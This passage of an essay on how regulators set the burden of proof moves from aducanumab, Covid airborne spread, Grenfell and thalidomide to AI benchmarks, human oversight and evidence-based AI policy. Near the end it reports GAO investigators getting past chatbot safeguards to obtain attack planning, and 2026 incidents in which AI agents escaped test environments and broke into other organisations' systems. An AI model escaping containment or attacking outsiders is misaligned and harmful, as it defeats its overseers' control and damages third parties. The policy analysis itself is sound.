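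The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease to go on sale if it changes a surrogate outcome that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, explained to the committee's chairman that the agency had strong evidence that the drug removed amyloid and judged this reasonably likely to help patients.

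The FDA had a case for its decision. Alzheimer's patients had seen no new treatment since 2003, so rejecting a drug that worked would have harmed them, and the law allowed the agency to accept a surrogate. The agency also didn't have to pick out a favorable result, since both trials showed the fall in amyloid. The weak point was the inference that less amyloid would mean slower decline. ENGAGE was evidence against that inference, because patients on the drug lost amyloid but declined as fast as those on placebo.

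The agency also changed its definition of success after the trials gave conflicting results under the original one. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that the agency never asked its advisory committee whether a fall in amyloid was an acceptable surrogate. Dunn's memo confirms that the committee did not directly discuss accelerated approval. Three members had resigned by September 2021.

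The FDA gave Biogen nine years to complete another trial of aducanumab that would show whether patients benefited. Biogen (2024) ended that trial early and stopped selling the drug, saying that its decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Aducanumab therefore left the market without anyone having shown whether it worked.

Later drugs partly support the amyloid theory. In a trial of lecanemab, another antibody that attacks amyloid, patients worsened by 1.21 points in 18 months on the same scale, compared with 1.66 points on placebo. That is about 27 percent less decline, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. This result also makes the good result in EMERGE more believable. But the difference is less than half a point on an 18-point scale, and specialists disagree about whether patients or their families would notice it.

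Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports on a dispute over a Cochrane review that pooled 17 trials of seven anti-amyloid antibodies and found little meaningful benefit. Many Alzheimer's researchers objected that 15 of the trials tested drugs that had failed or been withdrawn. The objection is good if the question is whether to prescribe lecanemab, because including worse drugs can make the average understate a better drug's benefit. It is weaker if the question is whether removing amyloid reliably helps patients, because a drug that removed amyloid without helping anyone is evidence that it doesn't. But some of the early antibodies removed hardly any amyloid, so their failures are weak evidence either way.

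### Benchmark scores as evidence of safety

AI regulators rarely have trials that measure the harm itself, so they rely more on surrogates than drug regulators do. One of the most common surrogates is a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that such scores can't support the guarantees people expect from them.

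Stanovsky and colleagues compare benchmarks with crash tests. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, inspectors can infer that it will also protect them at lower speeds, because under Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) a gentler stop means a smaller force. The researchers say that nothing similar exists for deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model makes good predictions on its training data. Nobody can tell from these numbers which features of a request the model responds to, so nobody knows which test questions would represent the requests it will receive later.

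In one example, a regulator tests a talking toy for children on six requests, three of them dangerous, and it refuses exactly those three. All three happen to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones do, so the toy might have learned to refuse any request with that word. It would then answer a child who said "provide instructions for building a bomb". The regulator could add requests to rule out this shortcut, but she can't list every shortcut a model might have learned.

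Checking every possible request is also infeasible. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that even proving that a language model will always start a sentence with a capital letter is "NP-complete", and no known method for solving such problems stays fast as they grow.

This is a strong argument against guarantees, but a regulator can often act without one. The researchers in the heart-drug trial did not know why encainide and flecainide killed people, but they had good reason to stop giving the drugs to similar patients. Random sampling can support a conclusion without a theory of the cause. If a chatbot answers 3,000 requests drawn at random from its real traffic and gives no dangerous answer, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 such requests.

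A chatbot that receives a million requests a day could stay below that failure rate and still give hundreds of dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones. Attackers deliberately look for unusual requests that get through, so regulators can learn much more from these statistics about accidents than about attacks.

Benchmarks are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If the toy explains how to build a bomb even once, the regulator knows that it can. Engineers can guarantee some properties of the output without understanding the model. For example, a short ordinary program could capitalise every sentence the model writes. But nobody can write an equally short program that recognises all dangerous advice.

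So a good benchmark score may be evidence of safety, but research has not shown that a model with a good score is safe. Researchers could learn more by checking whether models with better scores later cause fewer incidents in similar use.

Companies may have their own reasons to promote these tests. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that evaluations can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They quote Anthropic's 2024 response to a California bill, in which the company cited the "nascency" of evaluation science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. Yew and Judge do not claim the tests are ineffective. A test can serve a company's interests and still predict harm well, so a regulator has to examine its accuracy separately.

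### Human oversight

Stanovsky and colleagues distrust benchmarks, so they propose that a person approve the decisions of any high-risk deep learning system. This helps only if the person catches the system's mistakes. We easily assume that she will, because we expect a responsible adult watching a machine to stop it when it goes wrong.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that someone is assigned to press it, but it is much harder to find out whether that person would press it at the right time.

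Ben Green made this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also thought the policies made it easier for governments to defend faulty algorithms, because officials could point to the human in charge. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it.

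A more recent experiment supports part of his criticism. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot's advice on six invented patients to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained in using AI. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors averaged about 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against about 85 percent for those who received sound advice, so their training had not fully protected them. But the study was small, covered one kind of task, and compared bad advice with good advice. To test whether oversight works, researchers would have to compare the mistakes that reach patients when a doctor checks the chatbot with those that reach them when nobody does.

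An overseer who misses most errors may still be better than none. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong. If a clerk corrects 100 of these and overturns 50 good decisions, the number of wrong decisions falls to 450. If she corrects the same 100 but overturns 150 good decisions, it rises to 550. A regulator who judges her only by how often she overrules the system would rate her more highly in the second case, even though she adds more errors than she corrects.

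The evidence therefore shows that a human overseer does not always prevent errors, but not how much difference she makes in a particular job. Regulators could measure this by slipping answers already known to be right or wrong into the work she checks.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. Employers who screen applicants with such software must have an independent auditor compare how it treats people of different sexes and races. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The theory is that employers will fix or abandon biased software once the audit results are public.

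Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not conclude that the rest had broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in a decision and leaves employers to judge whether theirs do. An employer that has published no audit might use no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be ignoring it.

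This also makes the published audits hard to interpret. An employer whose tool did badly has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover the tool, so the audits that appear may come mostly from employers with good results. If so, a regulator who read only those audits would overestimate how fair hiring software in New York is.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticised the city's enforcement. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

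These figures show that the city did not enforce the law well, but too few employers carried out bias audits for anyone to tell whether the audits reduce discrimination. An official who disliked regulation might still cite the law as proof that audits don't work, and a supporter might cite the 18 reports as progress, though neither would have any evidence about what happened to job applicants.

### When a weak standard is worse than none

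*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which a weak safety standard makes products less safe. Regulators may overlook this possibility if they think such a standard can at worst have no effect. In it, a developer builds a general AI model and gives it some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can add more safety. The two companies share the revenue.

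In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer raises it from zero to β₀ and the specialist raises it further to β₁. If r is the revenue for each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share, and c₀ and c₁ set the companies' costs, their profits are:

developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the one before. To see how a standard can backfire, suppose r is 4, both costs are 1, and the companies split the revenue equally. Each company then earns 2 for every unit of safety in the final product. Without regulation, each adds one unit of safety, because adding more would cost it more than the addition earns. The product has a safety of 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

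Now a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8. The developer knows the specialist must reach 1.8, so it stops spending on safety. The specialist does all the safety work and still makes a small profit, so it stays in business. But it has no reason to go beyond 1.8, and the product is less safe than it was before the rule.

| Minimum safety required | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
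|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist: 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Specialist: 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| Developer: 1.2; specialist: 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

With these numbers, a minimum below 1.5 changes nothing, and one between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe. A minimum of 2.5 makes the product safer but eliminates the specialist's profit. In the last row, the regulator sets suitable standards for both companies, and the product is safer and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each benefits from the other's spending on safety, but neither would spend that much unless it knew that the other had to.

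Laufer and colleagues find that backfiring occurs in a wide range of settings, provided that, without the rule, the developer would have invested in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. They also study a version in which the companies choose both safety and performance, and bargain over the revenue after the regulator announces the rule. In one example with three specialists, a standard that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

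The result depends on safer products earning more money and on the specialist being able to make up for whatever safety the developer leaves out. A specialist may be able to add a filter for medical advice, but probably couldn't remove a dangerous ability that the developer had built into the model. The result also depends on the regulator being able to measure safety and on penalties being strict enough to make everyone comply, which was not the case in New York. Laufer and colleagues show that a weak rule can backfire, but offer no evidence that any existing rule has done so.

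The model is still a warning to officials who believe governments should regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying technology. If they judged the rule in the example by how many products met the standard, they would find perfect compliance. They would notice that the product's safety had fallen from 2 to 1.8 only if they compared it before and after the rule.

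## Deciding how much proof to demand

Once a regulator knows what would count as success, she has to decide how much evidence of success to require and who should supply it. The burden of proof is the rule, written or unwritten, that settles both questions. Every decision has a burden of proof, because something will happen even if nobody produces evidence. In that case, a criminal court acquits, a drug agency refuses to approve the drug, and most other regulators leave things as they are.

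An unequal burden of proof is reasonable if it reflects how serious each mistake would be, as it does in court. It becomes a distortion when it reflects a belief about which answer is true. Suppose a tenant smells gas, and her landlord, who has always thought the boiler was sound, won't act without an engineer's report. He has no report showing that the boiler is safe either, but it doesn't occur to him to want one.

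The landlord may be right to think a leak is unlikely, but if he therefore also requires more certainty before acting, he counts his doubt twice. He probably thinks he respects evidence, so the mistake is hard for him to notice. He could catch it by asking whether his own belief would pass the test he set for his tenant.

### Airborne spread of Covid-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, and it advised people to keep a metre apart, wash their hands and disinfect surfaces. On this theory, droplets are so heavy that they fall to the ground within a metre or two. Aerosols are lighter particles that float like cigarette smoke, so they can build up in a room and infect someone on the far side.

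Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the droplet theory to a reaction against the mistaken belief, held for most of history, that bad air carried disease. In the nineteenth century scientists found that cholera and malaria spread in other ways, and in 1910 the American health official Charles Chapin argued that infection through the air was very unlikely. His view became standard. Researchers did not show that tuberculosis was airborne until 1962, and before Covid most experts accepted as airborne only the few diseases that clearly infected people who had not been in the same room as the patient.

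This set a much higher standard of proof for airborne spread than for droplet spread. A disease that spread mostly at close range counted as droplet-borne without further evidence. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so both theories predict that people standing close together will infect each other most. That observation therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not have changed opinions.

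The official definition of a droplet had a similar weakness. In a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as an exhibit, health officials said the WHO counted any particle larger than 5 micrometres as a droplet. They added that particles of 5 to 10 micrometres can stay in the air beyond two metres. In still air, a particle 5 micrometres wide takes about half an hour to fall from head height. One that lands within seconds is closer to 100 micrometres wide.

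The day after its post, the WHO published a scientific brief noting that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. This was weak evidence, since contact tracers mostly looked for people who had been close to a patient and would have missed many infections across a room. Defenders of the droplet theory had better arguments. Early in 2020, each infected person passed the virus to two or three others on average, compared with 12 to 18 for measles, which everyone agreed was airborne. Many hospital staff had also treated patients in ordinary surgical masks without falling ill. These were good reasons to doubt that Covid spread as easily as measles, but they didn't rule out airborne transmission, since tuberculosis is also airborne and spreads far less easily than measles.

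In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an open letter, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, supported by 239 scientists. They pointed to a restaurant in China where video recordings showed no contact between three groups of diners who had caught the virus. They acknowledged that not everyone accepted airborne spread, but thought the evidence was more than strong enough to justify precautions. They asked for better ventilation, air filters and less crowding. Benedetta Allegranzi, a WHO official, replied that airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated places could not be ruled out, but that the evidence was not definitive. The WHO published detailed advice on ventilation in March 2021, eight months after the letter.

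In the meantime, governments and businesses spent heavily on cleaning surfaces. New York closed its subway overnight for about a year, partly to disinfect the trains. In April 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that touching a contaminated surface generally carried less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of infection. Nobody had demanded trials of surface cleaning before recommending it. That was reasonable in the first weeks, because cleaning seemed sensible and nobody knew much about the virus, but the same reasoning applied to opening windows.

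Hospital masks were a harder case. British guidance reserved FFP3 respirators, which fit tightly and filter out fine particles, for procedures thought to produce aerosols, and gave other staff looser surgical masks. The BBC's *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told* describes the IPC Cell's minutes from December 2020. The IPC Cell was the group of officials and health experts who drew up the guidance. Colin Brown of Public Health England told the meeting that "our understanding of aerosol transmission has changed" and raised the idea of moving to FFP3 masks as a precaution. The minutes appear to show that others disagreed.

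Susan Hopkins, a senior official at the agency that replaced Public Health England, told the inquiry that the evidence for respirators over surgical masks was weak. Trials support her on that. Mark Loeb and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 1,009 health workers to surgical masks or N95 respirators, a similar American type. About 10.5 percent of the surgical-mask group and 9.3 percent of the respirator group caught Covid. The results were consistent with anything from surgical masks cutting the infection rate by 23 percent to raising it by 69 percent, compared with respirators.

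The inquiry's lawyer asked why, if the evidence was so weak, the guidance had insisted on respirators for some procedures. Officials had accepted respirators for those procedures on the physics alone, but wanted trials everywhere else. They could have defended the difference by pointing to a shortage of respirators. That would have been a good reason to protect the staff at greatest risk first, but only until supplies recovered.

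The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the initial guidance was flawed because it was based on the assumption that the virus spread by contact. GMHC and the Hazards Campaign (2026), which campaign for workplace safety, write that the droplet assumption stayed in official guidance for more than fifteen months. They add that healthcare workers faced six times the public's risk of infection, but these workers also met far more infected people, so masks can't explain the whole difference.

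The first recommendation in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* reverses the burden of proof. Future guidance must allow for every plausible route of transmission until there is enough evidence to rule one out, and must explain the reasons for its precautions. The inquiry was more wary of restricting hospital visits. It recommended that restrictions be as light and short as possible, because an unnecessary ban can leave a patient to die alone, while opening a window unnecessarily only makes the room colder.

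In April 2024, after consulting around 500 experts, the WHO published new terminology for diseases that spread through the air. It dropped the 5-micrometre boundary between droplets and aerosols and replaced both terms with "infectious respiratory particles", which can be any size and can travel through the air and be inhaled or land on the eyes, nose or mouth. The WHO did not recommend respirators for every disease that spreads this way. In hospitals, calling a disease "airborne" had meant taking a set of expensive precautions, so anyone short of respirators had a reason to resist the word. Under the new terms, officials can agree on how a disease spreads and still disagree about which protections are worth the cost.

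### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in panels of polyethylene, a flammable plastic, between two thin aluminium sheets.

The government's fire safety guidance, Approved Document B, allowed panels on tall buildings if they met a standard called Class 0. Laboratories tested for Class 0 by measuring how flames spread across the surface of a small sample and how much heat it gave off. An aluminium-faced panel could do well on these tests even if its core burned fiercely once fire reached it. Class 0 was a surrogate outcome, and officials had evidence that it was a bad one. In 1999, after a fatal fire in a Scottish tower block, a parliamentary committee recommended that cladding on tall buildings be non-combustible or pass a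 full-scale fire test. It warned the government not to wait for a fire that killed many people before acting. In 2001, a large government test showed that panels with a polyethylene core burned violently. The department responsible kept the results confidential and left Class 0 in place.

Six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower, in 2009. In March 2013 the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to Eric Pickles, the minister in charge of building rules. She recommended that he review Approved Document B, make it clearer, particularly on how fire spreads over the outside of a building, and encourage landlords to fit sprinklers in high-rise housing. Pickles answered that a review would lead to a new edition in 2016 or 2017, but it had not appeared when Grenfell burned.

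The government had meanwhile made new rules harder to introduce. From 2011, under a policy called "one in, one out", a department that imposed a regulation with a cost to business had to remove another of equal cost. The government later raised the requirement to twice the cost, and then to three times. It had sensible reasons, since old rules pile up, officials rarely have a motive to remove them, and small firms pay for the paperwork. But an official who wanted a stricter cladding standard needed both evidence that it was worth the money and savings from somewhere else, while keeping Class 0 required neither.

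The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's Phase 2 report, published in September 2024, found that deregulation dominated the department's thinking so completely that "even matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded". Pickles had told the inquiry that the policy did not apply to fire safety, but the inquiry found that his officials' evidence and the documents of the time contradicted him. Even if he was right about the formal rule, the exemption would not have protected anyone if the officials who needed it didn't believe it existed.

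Deregulation can't explain everything that went wrong. The department had failed to act on the committee's warning and the 2001 test years before "one in, one out", under a different government. The inquiry also found systematic dishonesty among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation, and serious failings by the architects and builders. A prompt review might not have saved the tower either. Kirkham had asked for clearer guidance, not a ban on combustible panels, so officials could have rewritten the document and kept Class 0. But they would have had to look again at how fire spreads over the outside of buildings, and the department already had the 2001 results.

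### Why Frances Kelsey was right to ask for more

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sleeping pill. Doctors in West Germany, Britain and many other countries were already prescribing it. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency the month before. The law at the time allowed a company to start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

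Kelsey thought Merrell's evidence of safety was too thin. Much of it was doctors' favourable impressions, and the company had not properly studied how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug. She declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, and did so again each time Merrell returned with too little. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide. She then asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy, since a drug that damaged an adult's nerves might also harm a foetus.

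Merrell complained to her superiors about the delay. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. At least 10,000 children worldwide were born with defects. There were 17 known cases in the United States, where Merrell had given doctors more than two million tablets for trials.

| Case | Claim that needed proof | Assumption that needed none | People at risk during the wait |
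|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | The virus floats in indoor air | It spreads by droplets and touch | Hospital staff, patients and the public |
| Grenfell | A stricter cladding standard is worth its cost | Class 0 is good enough | Residents of clad towers |
| Thalidomide | The new drug is safe | Patients can manage with existing sleeping pills | People who slept badly |

The burden of proof Kelsey set was as unequal as the others, but she could justify it by the consequences of a mistake. Patients had other sleeping pills, so waiting did them little harm. The company also stood to profit and was in the best position to do the research. She would have had a weaker case for delay if the drug had been the first treatment for a fatal disease.

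Merrell could also have met her demands, because she asked for particular studies and explained what was missing. When new evidence arrived, she changed what she asked for. The British officials who kept Class 0 never specified what evidence would persuade them to replace it, and they already had a test in which the panels burned.

When Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide's approval at the FDA, she did not know that the drug caused birth defects. She would have been just as right to wait if it had turned out to be harmless, but few people would remember her for it. Because the story is so well known, it can make regulators think that asking for more proof is always the safe choice. An AI official follows her example when he wants proof that a new model is safe before its release, but not when he wants the same proof for a safeguard on a model already in use, because people keep using the model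 without the safeguard while he waits.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent disasters caused by the largest AI models. He wanted rules "rooted in science and fact". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that little scientific evidence showed advanced models would cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites both as examples of a standard of evidence so high that governments will systematically neglect some risks.

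Their main reason is that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies decide what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never released a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers prefer to work on what they can measure, so they train models not to insult groups of people but leave subtler prejudices in place. There is no data on harms that have never happened. The Challenger space shuttle, for example, flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Companies that would have to obey new rules also pay for much of the research.

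Casper and colleagues then distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that a poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, such as registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States and Britain one each.

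Recent calls for more evidence on AI have been compared with a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress that more proof was needed before acting on tobacco. The wording is strikingly similar, but by 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the doctor was dismissing it. The people who wrote to Newsom were pointing out that there was little evidence on AI.

One article that Casper and colleagues criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. They object that five of the 17 had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about these affiliations, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. Bommasani and his co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence about a risk only when a government is considering "highly committal" policy. They want research on marginal risk, meaning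 the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with a search engine or a library. A government that skips this research may restrict AI at great expense and leave the danger almost as large as before.

The same article calls for incident reporting, monitoring and outside testing of models. Casper and colleagues reply that it gives regulators no definite role in any of these, and that its milestones are too vague to tell when they have been met. Bommasani and a similar group went further in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), arguing that policy should itself help generate evidence. They proposed that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that governments monitor harm after release, and that the law protect independent researchers who test the models. Most of these proposals are also among the 15 goals.

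Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, signed Bommasani's first article and has written about AI risk with his colleague Sayash Kapoor. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they reject attempts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most things people can) because there is no past data to check the estimates against. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience, or preparing society to limit and recover from harm whatever form it takes.

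One of their examples is a fraudulent email. A model that writes a persuasive message has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to victims, so restricting the model will not help much. Email filters can catch the fraud whichever model wrote it. They fear that strict control over who may build powerful AI would concentrate the technology in a few companies and create a single point of failure. But they also want governments to collect evidence, and they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

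All three groups would therefore let a government require information from AI companies before it has proof of disaster, but they disagree about what else an unprecedented risk can justify. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a speculative estimate can't justify costly restrictions on models, and they prefer measures that would be useful whether the risk is large or small. Their approach sensibly avoids arguments over numbers nobody can check. But some measures, such as a limit on how powerful a model a company may train, are worth having only if the risk is fairly high, so a regulator who refuses to estimate the risk and leaves out the limit is still acting as if the risk were low.

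They also disagree about how much harm it does to ask companies for information. Casper and colleagues argue that when a registration rule catches the wrong company, the harm is some extra paperwork, which is "practically negligible" beside the large-scale risks of AI. But regulators should compare that harm with how much the paperwork would reduce those risks, which could also be small. New York's bias-audit law, a process rule, let employers decide whether it applied to them and produced too few audits to show whether hiring had become fairer.

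How much proof is enough also depends on the claim. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government's work for Congress, tried to get Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help plan attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators got past the safeguards on each platform in under 12 hours. The office agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. That matters for ranking the four platforms, but a single success is enough to show that someone can defeat a safeguard. Senator Maggie Hassan concluded from the report that, unless Congress acts, a major attack planned with AI is a question of "when – not if". That conclusion also requires evidence about how many people want to carry out such an attack and what else stops them.

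### How governments responded to the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped from their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Many officials had considered this risk speculative, and governments now had to decide what each party should have to prove.

The White House began with promises from AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super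 intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although its measures could later become law.

On 3 December officials and companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, and the board committees should have met to review compliance.

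The accord could produce useful evidence, since an auditor with good access would see far more than an outsider. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. The auditors will report to the companies' own boards. Two companies could both pass after quite different checks, and a regulator would have trouble telling which had better control over its agents. The accord also doesn't specify any result that would require a company to stop, so it leaves the burden of proof largely undefined.

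The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, took a different approach. News of its inquiry came one day after the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and demands records of incidents, safeguards and marketing (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The commission also intends to question senior executives under oath.

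The companies can't choose which of these documents to hand over, so the FTC avoids the selective disclosure that worries Casper and colleagues. But if the FTC goes to court, it will have to prove that a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, and a company might contain its agents badly without misleading any customers. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, so the same official helps oversee both approaches.

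EU law already required companies to show that they had their models under control. The EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) puts the maximum fine for poor safeguards at €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

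*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), summarised in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), reported that the EU AI Office had judged the voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions. According to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* (Diário de Notícias), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

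The law requires companies to report such incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that they had sent reports. But she told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) and other Portuguese media that she still lacked complete information. Her officials had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

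Her account partly supports Casper and colleagues. The office had to ask twice even with a reporting law, so a government that relied on voluntary disclosure would probably know less. But her account also exposes a gap in their proposal. A duty to report works only if companies monitor their agents well enough to notice incidents, and requiring a particular standard of monitoring begins to look like substantive regulation.

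European law may also not cover testing, where the incidents began. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the office will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents attacked. If courts accept that reading, companies will have to answer for an escape but not necessarily for the weak containment that preceded it.

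Narayanan and Kapoor's view also has some support, because stronger defences would have helped the attacked organisations whether the intruder was an AI agent or a criminal. But the harm began before the models were on sale, when only the developers could have contained them. Email filters and similar defences can help only after an agent has got out.

Bommasani and his co-authors think the incidents should make governments willing to require more. The evidence that agents can escape and attack outsiders is now good enough to justify binding rules on containment, even under a demanding standard of proof. It is much less direct evidence that AI will help someone build a biological weapon, so a regulator can accept rules on containment and still ask for more evidence before accepting rules on chemistry or biology.

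Some people in the industry now want to put the burden of proof on developers. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI repeated their calls for tighter rules on 30 November. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on model capability, which developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One measure he suggests is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It is easy to compare between companies, but somebody would still have to show how skill at prediction relates to danger.

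Pachocki made the proposal about a week after California sued OpenAI over its safeguards, so a sceptical official might dismiss it as public relations. She should check whether she would have accepted the same proposal from a university. A stronger objection is that nobody has yet defined the milestone, so a developer can't know what it has to prove.

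## Reading the results

A regulator who has the evidence she asked for still has to interpret it. The sceptic who marked down a good trial because she disliked the result was an invented example, and finding out whether real officials do the same takes experiments. Several research teams have given civil servants and politicians a small table of numbers with only one correct reading, and tested whether they misread it more often when the subject was political.

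### The skin cream and the minimum wage

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and of the department that then ran Britain's foreign aid. These people prepare policy advice for a living, and their employers require them to be impartial. About a fifth of them read about an invented trial of a cream for skin rashes, with these results:

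| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

They had to choose whether the trial showed that people who used the cream were more likely to get better than those who didn't, or more likely to get worse. The correct answer is that users were more likely to get worse. About 75 percent of the people who used the cream got better, against 84 percent of those who didn't. The comparison requires percentages because more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it. It is easy to conclude from the raw counts that the cream works, because the 223 users who got better far outnumber both the 75 users who got worse and the 107 non-users who got better.

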